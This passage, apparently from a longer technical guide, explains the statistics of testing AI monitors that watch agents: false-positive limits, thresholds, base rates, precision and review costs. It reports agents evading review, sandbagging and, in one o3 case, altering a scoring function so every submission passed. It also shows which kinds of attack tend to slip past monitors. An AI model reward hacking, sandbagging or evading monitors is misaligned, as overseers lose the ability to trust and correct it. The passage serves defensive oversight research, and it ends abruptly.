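A monitor that raises no false alarms in a test may still have a false-positive rate above zero. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of *n* clean episodes in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *f* gives an upper limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for side effects in small medical trials. It is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who report no complications, for samples of more than 30 patients. By the same rule, 300 clean episodes support the claim that a monitor's false-positive rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support "below 0.1%".

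Published limits are sometimes a little higher than the rule of three gives. One of Gao's monitors flagged none of 75 benign cases, so the rule gives a limit of 4%, but Gao reports 4.8%. Gao's interval is two-sided and allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end, which raises the 3 in the rule to about 3.7.

The rule of three also applies to misses. In one of Griffin and colleagues' tests, the agent completed its side task in about 125 episodes and the monitor missed none of them. The published interval for the miss rate is 0.0% to 0.0%, because Griffin and colleagues calculated it by resampling data that contained no misses, so every resample had none either. By the rule of three, the miss rate could still be as high as 2.4%, even if all 125 episodes were independent.

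Even a tiny false-positive rate can make most positive results wrong when the condition is rare. *The First Positive* (2022) discusses a medical test that gave no false positives in 13,000 people, for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. Every positive result is correct if the test's true false-positive rate is zero, but only 4.9% are correct if the rate is 1 in 13,000.

Treating the upper limit as the best estimate is also a mistake. A company that saw no false alarms in 300 episodes might plan for 1,000 unnecessary reviews per 100,000 episodes and get only 50. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that such caution can backfire in later calculations and recommends combining the data with other information about the rate.

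### Uncertainty in the threshold

A threshold calibrated on benign episodes is itself an estimate. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets, each with about 500 cases that should not be flagged. In each, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of those cases. The true false-positive rate was above 5% for about half of the data sets.

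Their remedy is a stricter threshold, chosen so that the true rate has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the target. In the invented test, this means flagging at most four of the 1,000 benign episodes instead of ten. The only threshold in the table that is strict enough is 90, which catches 45% of malicious episodes instead of 60%. Gao's thresholds are similarly strict. For one monitor with a 10% budget, the threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 benign scores, so only four of the 100 were above it. This helps explain why Gao's monitors often raised far fewer false alarms than their budgets allowed.

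This guarantee needs at least log 0.05 / log(1 − α) benign episodes, where α is the target false-positive rate. That is 59 episodes for a 5% target and 299 for 1%, about the same as the rule of three gives. With 299 episodes, the threshold has to be the highest benign score. The detector of network probing described earlier also used 299 benign streams and a 1% target, but set its threshold at the third-highest score. Its false-positive rate is 1% on average across calibration sets, but any one set has about a 42% chance of giving a rate above 1%.

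An error in the threshold also changes the catch rate. If the ten most suspicious benign episodes happen to look unusually innocent, the threshold will be too low and the monitor will seem to catch more than it really does at a 1% false-positive rate. Testers can estimate the combined uncertainty with a bootstrap, which treats the data as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it:

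1. Draw 1,000 episodes at random from the 1,000 benign ones, putting each back before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw 200 episodes from the 200 malicious ones in the same way.
3. Reset the threshold so that it flags 1% of the new benign sample.
4. Calculate the catch rate on the new malicious sample.
5. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the catch rates is the interval.

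If testers skipped the third step and kept the threshold at 80, the interval for the invented monitor's catch rate would be about 53% to 67%. Resetting the threshold widens it to roughly 45% to 69%, assuming scores are spread evenly between the thresholds in the table. Most of the widening is at the lower end, because the ROC curve is steepest at low false-positive rates. Adding malicious episodes would do little to narrow this interval, since much of the uncertainty comes from the benign episodes.

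The same difference appears in real medical data. In *pROC*, a paper about software for ROC curves, Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) analysed a neurological score used to predict how 141 patients would recover from a brain haemorrhage. At a fixed threshold, the interval for the catch rate ran from 26% to 54%. At a fixed false-positive rate of 10%, with the curve rebuilt in every round, it ran from 33% to 69%. Robin and colleagues point out that the two intervals apply to different questions. The first is appropriate for a company that has already fixed its threshold, but the company also needs an interval for the false-positive rate.

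Bootstraps that hold an estimated quantity fixed tend to give intervals that are too narrow. *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (2026) found this for a different quantity, a parameter that transforms the test scores. But according to *A smooth ROC curve estimator based on log-concave density estimates* (2011), one established interval that does allow for an uncertain threshold still performs poorly when samples are small and the true catch rate is 95% or more.

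### Setting and testing a threshold on the same episodes

A false-positive rate measured on the episodes used to set the threshold is usually too low. Suppose testers have 100 benign episodes and choose the lowest threshold that flags only one of them, which is just above the second-highest score. A new benign episode is equally likely to take any of 101 places in the ranking, and two of them are above the second-highest score, so the expected false-positive rate is 2/101, or about 2%. The testers would report a catch rate at a 1% false-positive rate when the expected rate is about 2%. With 1,000 benign episodes and a threshold that flags ten of them, the bias is much smaller, since the expected rate is 11/1,001, or about 1.1%.

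The bias grows if testers also use the same episodes to choose among several prompts or scoring scales, because the winner is chosen partly for how well it fits those episodes. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) measured a related effect by drawing thousands of small studies from a pool of 44,503 people. Each simulated study picked the cut-off with the best combined sensitivity and specificity, then reported its accuracy on the same people. On average, this overstated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points with 100 participants and 1.8 points with 1,000. The simulated studies chose cut-offs using both depressed and healthy participants, so these figures don't carry over directly to thresholds set on benign episodes alone.

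Measuring the false-positive rate on a second benign set, as Pramod and colleagues did, avoids this bias. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of a classifier that screens agents' replies, fixed its rule for choosing the threshold before collecting data. It then applied the rule to one set of legitimate replies and counted false alarms on 192 others. Splitting the data leaves fewer episodes for choosing the threshold and for measuring the rate, which is another reason to collect many benign episodes.

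### Episodes that are not independent

All the intervals so far assume that episodes are independent. But testers often run an agent many times on a few tasks. A monitor that misses one attempt at a task may miss all the others for the same reason, so the later misses add little information.

Suppose the 200 malicious episodes in the invented test came from 20 tasks, with ten attempts at each. If the monitor always caught either all ten attempts at a task or none, the testers would effectively have only 20 observations. Even with the threshold fixed, the interval around the 60% catch rate would run from 36% to 81%, instead of 53% to 67%. Similarly, if benign episodes from the same task always gave the same result, 300 episodes from 30 tasks with no false alarms would support only the claim that the false-positive rate is below 10%.

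Real data usually fall between these extremes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error (SE), the typical size of the random error in a rate:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(independent) + (1/*n*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*).

Here *sᵢ* is the result for one episode, such as 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and *s̄* is the average result. The sum covers all pairs of different episodes from the same task. If results within a task tend to agree, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

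Repeated readings of one episode by the same monitor are not independent either. Reading each of 200 episodes five times gives 1,000 scores from only 200 episodes. The extra readings average out the monitor's randomness, but not the luck of which episodes are in the test. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, a second answer to each question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Understated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so correct intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

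A hierarchical bootstrap handles both problems by resampling at each level. Griffin and colleagues draw pairs of a user's task and a side task, then episodes within each pair, then the monitor's readings of each episode, and repeat this 2,000 times. A pair on which the monitor does poorly may appear three times in one round and not at all in the next, which changes the miss rate much more than swapping individual episodes would.

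Their highest miss rate, 23.0%, came from 100 episodes and has an interval of 10.8% to 36.8%. For 100 independent episodes, the interval would be about 15% to 32%. The wider interval is roughly what 40 independent episodes would give.

Even that may be too narrow for conclusions about other kinds of harm. In the version of this attack with a 22.7% miss rate, almost all the misses came from two of the five side tasks. One was removing the login requirement, which had the 74% miss rate given earlier, and the other had a 45% miss rate. Griffin and colleagues resample pairs of tasks, but not the side tasks themselves. If the five side tasks were the independent units, the standard error would be about 15 percentage points, more than twice what the published interval implies. Adding more side tasks would reduce this uncertainty much more than running more attempts at the same five.

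When a test has clustered data and a calibrated threshold, testers should resample whole clusters and reset the threshold in every resampling round. Bürger and colleagues do something similar in their study of medical diagnoses. In each round, they reapply the cut-off that determines which cases count toward the score, because cases near the cut-off can move in or out.

### Comparing two monitors

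Most of the random error in a monitor's measured catch rate comes from which episodes are in the test, and two monitors tested on the same episodes share that error. Suppose a second monitor catches 134 of the 200 invented malicious episodes, or 67%, compared with 60% for the original.

| Invented data | Second monitor catches | Second monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Original monitor catches** | 114 | 6 |
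| **Original monitor misses** | 20 | 60 |

The second monitor is probably better, even though the monitors' separate intervals, about 53% to 67% and 60% to 73%, overlap. Both monitors read the same 200 episodes and agree on 174. Only the 26 on which they disagree help show which is better, and the second monitor is right on 20 of those. A paired analysis, which uses the difference on each episode, gives an interval of 2 to 12 percentage points for the difference between the monitors' rates. If each monitor had read a different set of 200 episodes, the interval would run from −2 to 16 points, and the second monitor might be no better.

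This calculation treats the thresholds as fixed. Testers can include the thresholds' uncertainty by using a bootstrap. In each round, they draw one sample of episodes for both monitors, reset both thresholds and subtract one catch rate from the other. Robin and colleagues' software compares ROC curves in this way.

Even a paired comparison is imprecise when the test is very small. Gao compared two monitors on 38 malicious cases. At a 5% budget, one monitor caught two cases and the other caught one, a difference of 2.6 percentage points with an interval from 0 to 7.9. At a 10% budget, both monitors made the same decision on every malicious case, so the bootstrap interval for the difference had zero width. This interval has the same flaw as Griffin and colleagues' interval for a monitor with no misses. Gao had set a minimum of 40 malicious cases in advance and did not use these results to choose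 a monitor.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a given difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, it is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × variance of the paired differences / (difference)².

If two monitors disagree on 13% of episodes, as in the invented example, detecting a difference of 7 percentage points between them takes about 200 malicious episodes, and detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 1,100. Clustered episodes or uncertain thresholds would raise both numbers.

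Comparing many monitors also makes chance differences more likely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the number of pairs among *K* systems as *K*(*K* − 1)/2. Eight monitors make 28 pairs, and one or two of these would be expected to show a "significant" difference even if all eight monitors were equally good. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, corrects for every pair, including those a researcher might not have planned to report.

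### Misbehaviour among the "benign" episodes

Larger samples do not fix wrong labels. Suppose ten of the 1,000 episodes labelled benign contain misbehaviour that nobody noticed. This could happen if testers assumed that episodes from ordinary use were honest, or if an agent with no side task tampered with a test anyway. A good monitor will give these ten episodes high scores, and correctly flagging them could use up a budget of 1%. The monitor would then appear to have a false-positive rate of 1% when the true rate was zero.

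The mislabelled episodes would also lower the invented monitor's measured catch rate. At a threshold of 80, it would flag about six of the ten mislabelled episodes along with about ten honest ones. To get back to ten flags, the testers would have to raise the threshold until the true false-positive rate was only about 0.5%, which would lower the measured catch rate from 60% to about 48%. The effect is far worse at a budget of 0.1%, which allows only one flag. Even a monitor that ranked every malicious episode above every honest one would have to pass nine of the ten mislabelled episodes, and would catch only about a tenth of the malicious ones.

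Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021) analyse the same problem in general terms in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*. In one of their simulated examples, 15% of the cases used to set the threshold belong to the other class. A threshold that appears to give a 5% false-positive rate actually gives about 0.6%, and it catches 30% of the cases it should, compared with 64% if the labels were correct. Their correction requires a cautious limit on how many labels are wrong, because an ordinary estimate does not reliably keep the false-positive rate below the target.

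The simplest check is to read the highest-scoring benign episodes before settling on a threshold. At a 1% budget there are about ten per 1,000, and they have the most influence on the result. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, a 2026 audit of a system that detects malicious instructions, sampled just eight records and found one labelled benign that was an explicit request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls. The detector had been right to flag it. When testers compare monitors, they should check the top-scoring benign episodes from each one and apply the corrected labels to all of them. If they check only one monitor's flags, its correct flags stop counting as false positives while the other monitors' correct flags still do.

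## Applying the results at realistic base rates

In the invented test, one episode in six is malicious because the testers chose to make 200 malicious episodes and 1,000 benign ones. In real use the share might be one in 50, or one in 10,000. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rarer in the real world than in a benchmark designed to study it. To predict how many of its monitor's flags will be real, and how much harm will go unflagged, a company has to combine the test results with an estimate of its own base rate.

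### Precision and Bayes' rule

Let *b* be the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Correct flags make up *bc* of all episodes and false alarms make up (1 − *b*)*f*. Precision, the share of flagged episodes that are malicious, is therefore

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

This is Bayes' rule applied to a monitor. The test measures the chance that the monitor flags a malicious episode, and the formula converts this into the chance that a flagged episode is malicious. At a threshold of 80, *c* is 60% and *f* is 1%. The next table applies these rates to a million episodes.

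| Base rate (invented data, threshold 80) | Malicious | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6, as in the test | 166,667 | 100,000 | 66,667 | 8,333 | 92% |
| 1 in 50 | 20,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 9,800 | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 9,990 | 5.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 9,999 | 0.6% |

The monitor is equally good in every row. But at a base rate of one in 10,000, there are 9,999 benign episodes for each malicious one, and a 1% false-positive rate produces about 100 false alarms. Reviewers would open 168 flagged episodes for each real case they found.

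Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In his example, 20 of a million daily log records come from intrusions. A detector that caught all 20 and flagged only one in 100,000 harmless records would still raise about ten false alarms a day, about a third of all its alarms.

Bayes' rule is easier to use in terms of odds:

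odds that a flag is real = odds that any episode is malicious × (*c* / *f*).

In the invented test, *c* / *f* is 60 and the odds that an episode is malicious are 1 to 5, so the odds that a flag is real are 60 to 5, or 12 to 1. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the odds that a flag is real are only 60 to 9,999. For half the flags to be real at that base rate, *c* / *f* would have to be 9,999, so even a monitor that caught every malicious episode could wrongly flag only about 0.01% of benign ones. By the rule of three, testers would need about 30,000 benign episodes with no false alarms to show that a monitor's false-positive rate was that low.

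The base rate affects the precision and the number of reviews needed for each catch, but not the catch rate or the false-positive rate. Those two rates will be the same in deployment as in the test if the episodes of each kind are similar.

The base rate also affects how to interpret a probability reported by a monitor. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, prompts monitors for the percentage probability that the user would want the episode flagged. Suppose a monitor's probabilities are accurate on the invented test, and it gives an episode 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The odds were 1 to 5 before the monitor read the episode, so the evidence in the episode multiplied them by 45. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the same evidence gives odds of 45 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.4%. Changing the base rate doesn't change the order of the scores, so the ROC curve and any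 threshold calibrated on benign episodes stay the same.

### How often agents misbehave in real use

Base rates are hard to measure, partly because the only practical way to search thousands of sessions is to use another monitor, which makes its own mistakes. Transluce, which makes tools for analysing agents' behaviour, ran language-model judges on real coding sessions. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) reports severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and in 0.0% of 3,671 of Transluce's own sessions.

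"Monitor evasion" here means that the agent weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission, for example by merging code without authorisation or falsely claiming that a review agent had approved it. The term does not refer to a monitor missing something. A case was severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, there was evidence of malicious intent, or the consequences were significant, such as when an agent pushed unreviewed code directly to production.

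To build the judge, the researchers gave the model Claude Fable a rough description of the behaviour and some annotated sessions. Fable expanded these into a rubric with a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples from sessions that people had spot-checked. The researchers reviewed the rubric and rewrote parts of it by hand. In later steps, they focused on removing false positives among the severe cases. The judge also marked whether each decision was a "tough call".

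False positives matter a great deal when the behaviour is rare. Rearranging the equation for the flagged share gives

base rate = (flagged share − *f*) / (*c* − *f*),

where *c* and *f* are now the judge's own catch rate and false-positive rate. If the judge caught 90% of severe cases and wrongly flagged 1% of other sessions, a flagged share of 1.9% would imply a true rate of only 1.0%. If it wrongly flagged 1.9%, there might be no severe cases at all. In the other direction, a judge with no false positives that caught only 60% of cases would imply a true rate of 3.2%.

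The result from Transluce's own sessions is some evidence that the 1.9% is not mostly false alarms. The judge found at most one severe case in 3,671, since the rate rounds to 0.0%, so it rarely raises false alarms on that kind of work. But the honest sessions in SWE-chat may be different. Misses are harder to rule out, because the later checks focused on false positives and the judge can only find evasion that leaves a trace in the session.

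The difference between the two collections is far too large to be due to chance, so there is no single base rate for coding agents. If the invented monitor worked equally well on these behaviours, its precision at a threshold of 80 would be 54% on the SWE-chat sessions, but under 2% at a base rate of one severe case in 3,671 sessions. Zhang warns against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

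OpenAI said in March 2026 that it had monitored a much larger deployment, with tens of millions of internal coding episodes over five months, according to the trade publication IT Brief Australia. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious misalignment, such as coherent scheming.

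If the total was 20 million episodes, the monitor raised one moderate alert for every 20,000. This flagged share can't be treated as the base rate of misbehaviour. Many of the alerts came from deliberate internal red-teaming, in which employees test the system by provoking misbehaviour, and others may have been false alarms. The count also excludes any misbehaviour the monitor missed. Even if all 1,000 alerts were real, the base rate would be 0.008% with a monitor that caught 60% of misbehaviour and 0.5% with one that caught only 1%.

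The alert count sets an upper bound on the false-positive rate. With 1,000 alerts in 20 million episodes, the monitor can have raised moderate alerts on at most about 0.005% of honest work, which is 1/200 of the 1% false-positive rate common in tests. A catch rate measured at that 1% rate would probably be too optimistic for a system with so few alerts, unless its monitor separated honest from malicious work much better than the one in the test.

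### A test of AI auditors

In autumn 2026, Andy Hall and Dan Thompson tested language models as auditors that search agents' records for misbehaviour. The background was METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help analyse them. METR warned that these models were often unreliable and that it might not have caught all their errors.

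In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran METR's earlier tests on MALT, the dataset of agent runs, some of which people had labelled for misbehaviour. They used two of METR's original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They added a second dataset, of risky actions agents had taken for real users. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused the task. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept close to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable.

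At a 5% false-positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system to solve a programming problem. It noticed that it shared a software library with the grading program, described its plan in its reasoning, and altered the scoring function so that every submission would pass. In most of the sandbagging cases, researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning.

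OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on what appears to be the same study, gives more exact figures. GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking, and catch rates for sandbagging ranged from 71% to 81%. There were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%.

The ratio of false alarms to real catches depends on the base rate as much as on the auditor. An auditor with a catch rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 5% would have a precision of 40%, or 1.5 false alarms for each real catch, if about 3.3% of episodes were malicious. If one in 1,000 were malicious, the same auditor would raise 51 false alarms for each real catch. At one in 10,000, it would raise about 510. An auditor that catches 98% of misbehaviour can therefore be impractical if people have to check every flag.

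Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are not yet suitable where it is important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. When misbehaviour is rare, however, a small error in the false-positive rate can greatly change that estimate. Suppose an auditor with these rates flags 5.1% of a company's episodes. By the formula for the base rate, about 0.11% are malicious. But if the false-positive rate is actually 4.9%, the base rate is twice as high, and if it is 5.1%, the base rate could be zero. Measuring a false-positive rate near 5% to within a tenth of a percentage point would take more than 180,000 independent benign episodes.

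A better method is for people to check a random sample of the flags. The base rate is then

base rate = flagged share × precision / catch rate,

and the company doesn't need to know the false-positive rate. At a true base rate of one in 1,000, about 19 of every 1,000 flags would be real. That is enough to estimate the base rate to within a factor of about 1.6, if the catch rate from the test is right.

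### Choosing a threshold by costs

A company that knows its base rate can weigh false alarms against misses directly. Let *A* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. The average cost per episode is

*b*(1 − *c*)*M* + (1 − *b*)*fA*.

Lowering the threshold raises the catch rate by some amount Δ*c* and the false-positive rate by Δ*f*. The change reduces the cost if *b* Δ*c* *M* is greater than (1 − *b*) Δ*f* *A*, which means

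Δ*c* / Δ*f* > ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (*A* / *M*).

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve between the two thresholds. In the invented test, the slope falls steadily as the threshold falls, so the company should keep lowering the threshold until the slope no longer exceeds the right side. If a curve gets steeper further along, comparing total costs is safer.

Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the right-hand side is 9,999 / 1,000, or about 10. At one in 1,000, it is about 1. The table gives the total loss over a million episodes, counting each false alarm as one unit.

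| Threshold (invented data) | ROC slope from the row above | Cost at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 | Cost at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | – | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 90 | 112.5 | 59,000 | 554,000 |
| 80 | 25 | **50,000** | 410,000 |
| 70 | 7.5 | 55,000 | 280,000 |
| 60 | 3.5 | 68,000 | 230,000 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 110,000 | **200,000** |
| Flag everything | 0.11 | 1,000,000 | 999,000 |

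The best threshold in the table is 80 at a base rate of one in 10,000 and 50 at one in 1,000. At one in 10,000, a threshold of 50 would be worse than having no monitor, because the 100,000 false alarms would cost more than the 90 catches would save.

A tenfold error in the base rate is quite plausible, given the difference between Transluce's two collections, and here it roughly doubles the cost whether the estimate is too high or too low. If a company used a threshold of 80 when the base rate was one in 1,000, its cost would be 410,000 instead of 200,000. If it used 50 when the base rate was one in 10,000, its cost would be 110,000 instead of 50,000. Choosing between neighbouring thresholds matters much less. At one in 10,000, the costs at 80 and 70 differ by only a tenth, and the slope between them depends on just 20 false alarms in the test.

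The harm from a miss is even harder to estimate than the base rate. If a false alarm takes ten minutes of a reviewer's time, a miss that is 1,000 times as bad is equivalent to about 167 hours of work. That might be reasonable for a disabled test in an unimportant program, but far too low for a stolen password to critical infrastructure. If a miss were 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the right side would be about 0.1 at a base rate of one in 10,000. Even the last slope in the table is slightly higher than that, so the best policy would be to review every episode.

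No company has enough people to review a million episodes by hand, so the number of reviewers will often determine the threshold. The cost calculation can still show whether to hire more of them. At a base rate of one in 10,000, about one in 1,300 of the episodes scoring from 70 to 79 is malicious. If a miss does as much harm as 100,000 false alarms, reviewing an episode in that range prevents harm equal to about 75 times the cost of the review, on average. A company that sets its threshold at 80 because it is short of reviewers would then have good reason to hire more.

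### When one catch is enough

There is a good argument that low precision, even 0.6%, matters little if a single catch is decisive. Many copies of an agent use the same underlying model. If reviewers confirm that one copy has tried to sabotage its work, the company can suspend the others, search their past episodes and perhaps retrain the model. Finding one attempt might therefore easily justify thousands of wasted reviews.

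Repeated attempts make a catch much more likely. If the agent misbehaves in five episodes and the invented monitor catches each with an independent 60% chance, the chance of at least one catch is

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%.

The company could use a stricter threshold of 90. The monitor would then catch 45% of malicious episodes, which still gives a 95% chance of catching at least one of five, and false alarms would fall from about 10,000 to 4,000 per million episodes.

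The calculation assumes that the monitor catches or misses each attempt independently, which is doubtful when one agent repeats the same kind of harm. Suppose the monitor always catches 60% of the methods an agent might use and never catches the other 40%. Its average catch rate is 60%, but an agent that uses one method five times has a 40% chance of escaping every time, the same as if it had acted once. If the monitor instead catches half the methods 90% of the time and the rest 30% of the time, the chance of at least one catch in five attempts is about 92%. Any such variation between methods makes the true chance of at least one catch lower than the one calculated from the average rate.

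Griffin and colleagues' results show how large the effect could be. One method had a pooled miss rate of 22.7%, but it missed 74% of attempts to remove a login requirement. If every attempt escaped independently at the pooled rate, all five attempts in a series would escape in about one series out of 1,700. At the 74% rate, all five would escape 22% of the time, even if those misses were independent.

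Auditors can also miss many sabotage mechanisms even when they audit each record several times. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) describes a test with 33 mechanisms. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each identified 17 at least partially when its two audits of each record were pooled. Human auditors also identified 17, with three to six audits of each record. Auditors may have missed some of the remaining mechanisms by chance, but others are probably hard for any auditor to find in the record, and reading it again would help little with those.

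The argument also assumes that reviewers open the flagged episodes and recognise the misbehaviour. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the monitor flags about 10,000 of a million episodes. If reviewers have time for only 1,000 of these and choose them at random, the chance that they open a given malicious episode falls from 60% to 6%, and the chance that they open at least one of five such episodes falls from 99% to about 27%. Low precision therefore still matters, because false alarms take up time reviewers need to find the decisive case.

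Finally, the monitor has to catch the agent before a missed attempt does serious damage. If each attempt independently has a 40% chance of going unflagged, there is a 92% chance that at least one of five will. If the agent is making small changes to a program over several weeks, catching the third may be soon enough. If the first attempt could destroy a database or copy the model to an outside server, the relevant figure is the 40% chance of missing that attempt.

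### Adding a second check

Companies can raise precision by sending every flagged episode to a second, more expensive check before a person sees it. Suppose the second check catches 90% of malicious episodes, has a false-positive rate of 1%, and makes its mistakes independently of the first monitor. At a threshold of 80 and a base rate of one in 10,000, a million episodes would go through the two checks like this:

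| Invented data | Malicious | Benign | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 100 | 999,900 | – |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 60 | 9,999 | 0.6% |
| Also flagged by the second check | 54 | 100 | 35% |

The first monitor multiplies the odds by 60 and the second by 90, so together they raise the odds from 1:9,999 to about 54:100. Adding the second monitor cuts human reviews from about 10,000 to 154, or from nearly 1,700 hours to 26 at ten minutes each. It also adds six misses, because the combined catch rate is 60% × 90%, or 54%.

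Because so few episodes now need human review, the company can lower the first threshold. At 50, the first monitor flags 90 malicious episodes and about 100,000 benign ones, and the second check passes 81 malicious and 1,000 benign ones to human reviewers. Precision drops to 7.5%, but the reviewers catch 81 of the 100 malicious episodes with about 1,100 reviews. With the first monitor alone at a threshold of 80, they would catch 60 with about 10,000 reviews. However, the second check now has to read about 100,000 episodes, so it must be cheap enough to run at that scale.

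Two language models are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes. An honest agent that changes passwords or deletes old records can look suspicious to both. If the second check wrongly flagged 20% of the benign episodes that the first monitor had flagged, people would receive about 2,000 false alarms instead of 100, and precision would be 2.6% instead of 35%. Testers therefore have to measure the second check's false-positive rate and catch rate on episodes that the first monitor has already flagged. A 1% false-positive rate on ordinary benign work is weak evidence about these harder cases, and the malicious episodes that the first monitor flags are not a random sample either.

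A second check can be a different model, a model with more information, or an agent that investigates, such as the one in OpenAI's system. If the second check can inspect files or rerun a program, it has evidence that was not in the episode's text, so it is less likely to repeat the first monitor's mistakes. But *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* points out that relying more on AI auditors means developers must either be able to trust them or design the system to remain safe if an auditor is untrustworthy. Two checks that use the same untrustworthy model could pass the same malicious episode on purpose.

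That work also reports that its auditors' AUROC would not be sufficient where sabotage is less common. Each real case would then come with many more false alarms. A second check with independent errors can offset part of this increase. For precision to reach 50% in the invented example, the second check would have to multiply the odds that a flagged case is real by about 167 instead of 90. With a catch rate of 90%, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.54%.

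### Estimating how much the monitor missed

Reviewing flags shows how many are correct, but not how many malicious episodes the monitor missed. To estimate that, reviewers also have to read some unflagged episodes. In the example with a million episodes and a base rate of one in 10,000, about 990,000 episodes are unflagged, and 40 of these are malicious. A random 5% sample of the unflagged episodes would contain about 49,500, of which two, on average, would be malicious. At ten minutes an episode, reading the sample would take more than 8,000 hours.

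If the reviewers found exactly two misses, they would multiply by 20 and estimate 40 in total. That estimate would be very uncertain. The 95% interval for an expected count, given two observed cases, runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the true number of misses could be anywhere from about 5 to 144. With 60 confirmed catches, the monitor's catch rate could be between 29% and 92%. If there really were 40 misses, there would also be a 13% chance that the sample contained none of them. By the rule of three, an empty sample would still be compatible with about 60 misses, or a catch rate as low as 50%.

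Reviewers can find more misses by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. If real episodes have the same spread of scores as those in the invented test, 15 of the 40 missed episodes score from 70 to 79, along with about 20,000 benign ones. By reading all of these, reviewers would find the 15 misses with less than half the work of the 5% sample. But to estimate the total number of misses, they also need to read a random sample of lower-scoring episodes and weight each miss they find by the inverse of its chance of selection. For example, a miss from a group in which they read one episode in 50 counts as 50 misses.

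The lowest scores cause most of the uncertainty. Ten of the 40 misses score below 50, among about 900,000 benign episodes. In these ten, the agent evaded the monitor most completely, and a sample concentrated near the threshold could easily contain none of them. Using another AI to read the sample would reduce the work, but false positives would again far outnumber real misses. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the AI would wrongly flag about 495 of the 49,500 episodes in the random sample, and people would have to find the two real misses among them.

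Reports from other people offer an easier way to check a monitor's catch rate. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI said its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed. If the reported cases were a random sample of all misbehaviour, the share that the monitor flagged would estimate its catch rate. Flagging all of 10 reported cases would support a catch rate above about 74%, and flagging all of 100 would support one above 97%. But employees are most likely to report misbehaviour that is easy to see, which is probably also the easiest for the monitor to catch.

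Companies can also plant episodes of known agent misbehaviour in real traffic. This can test the whole system, including the reviewers, without a search for rare real cases. If red-teamers planted 200 episodes and the system caught 120, the catch rate would be 60% whatever the base rate, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour they thought to plant. OpenAI runs tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, carries out red-teaming, and audits current internal traffic. The audits are important because recorded incidents include only misbehaviour that a person or monitor has already noticed.

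## Judging a published evasion result

AI developers now publish evasion results alongside their new models. According to Griffin and colleagues, recent system cards from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all include them. To judge any such result, a reader can ask seven questions, in this order:

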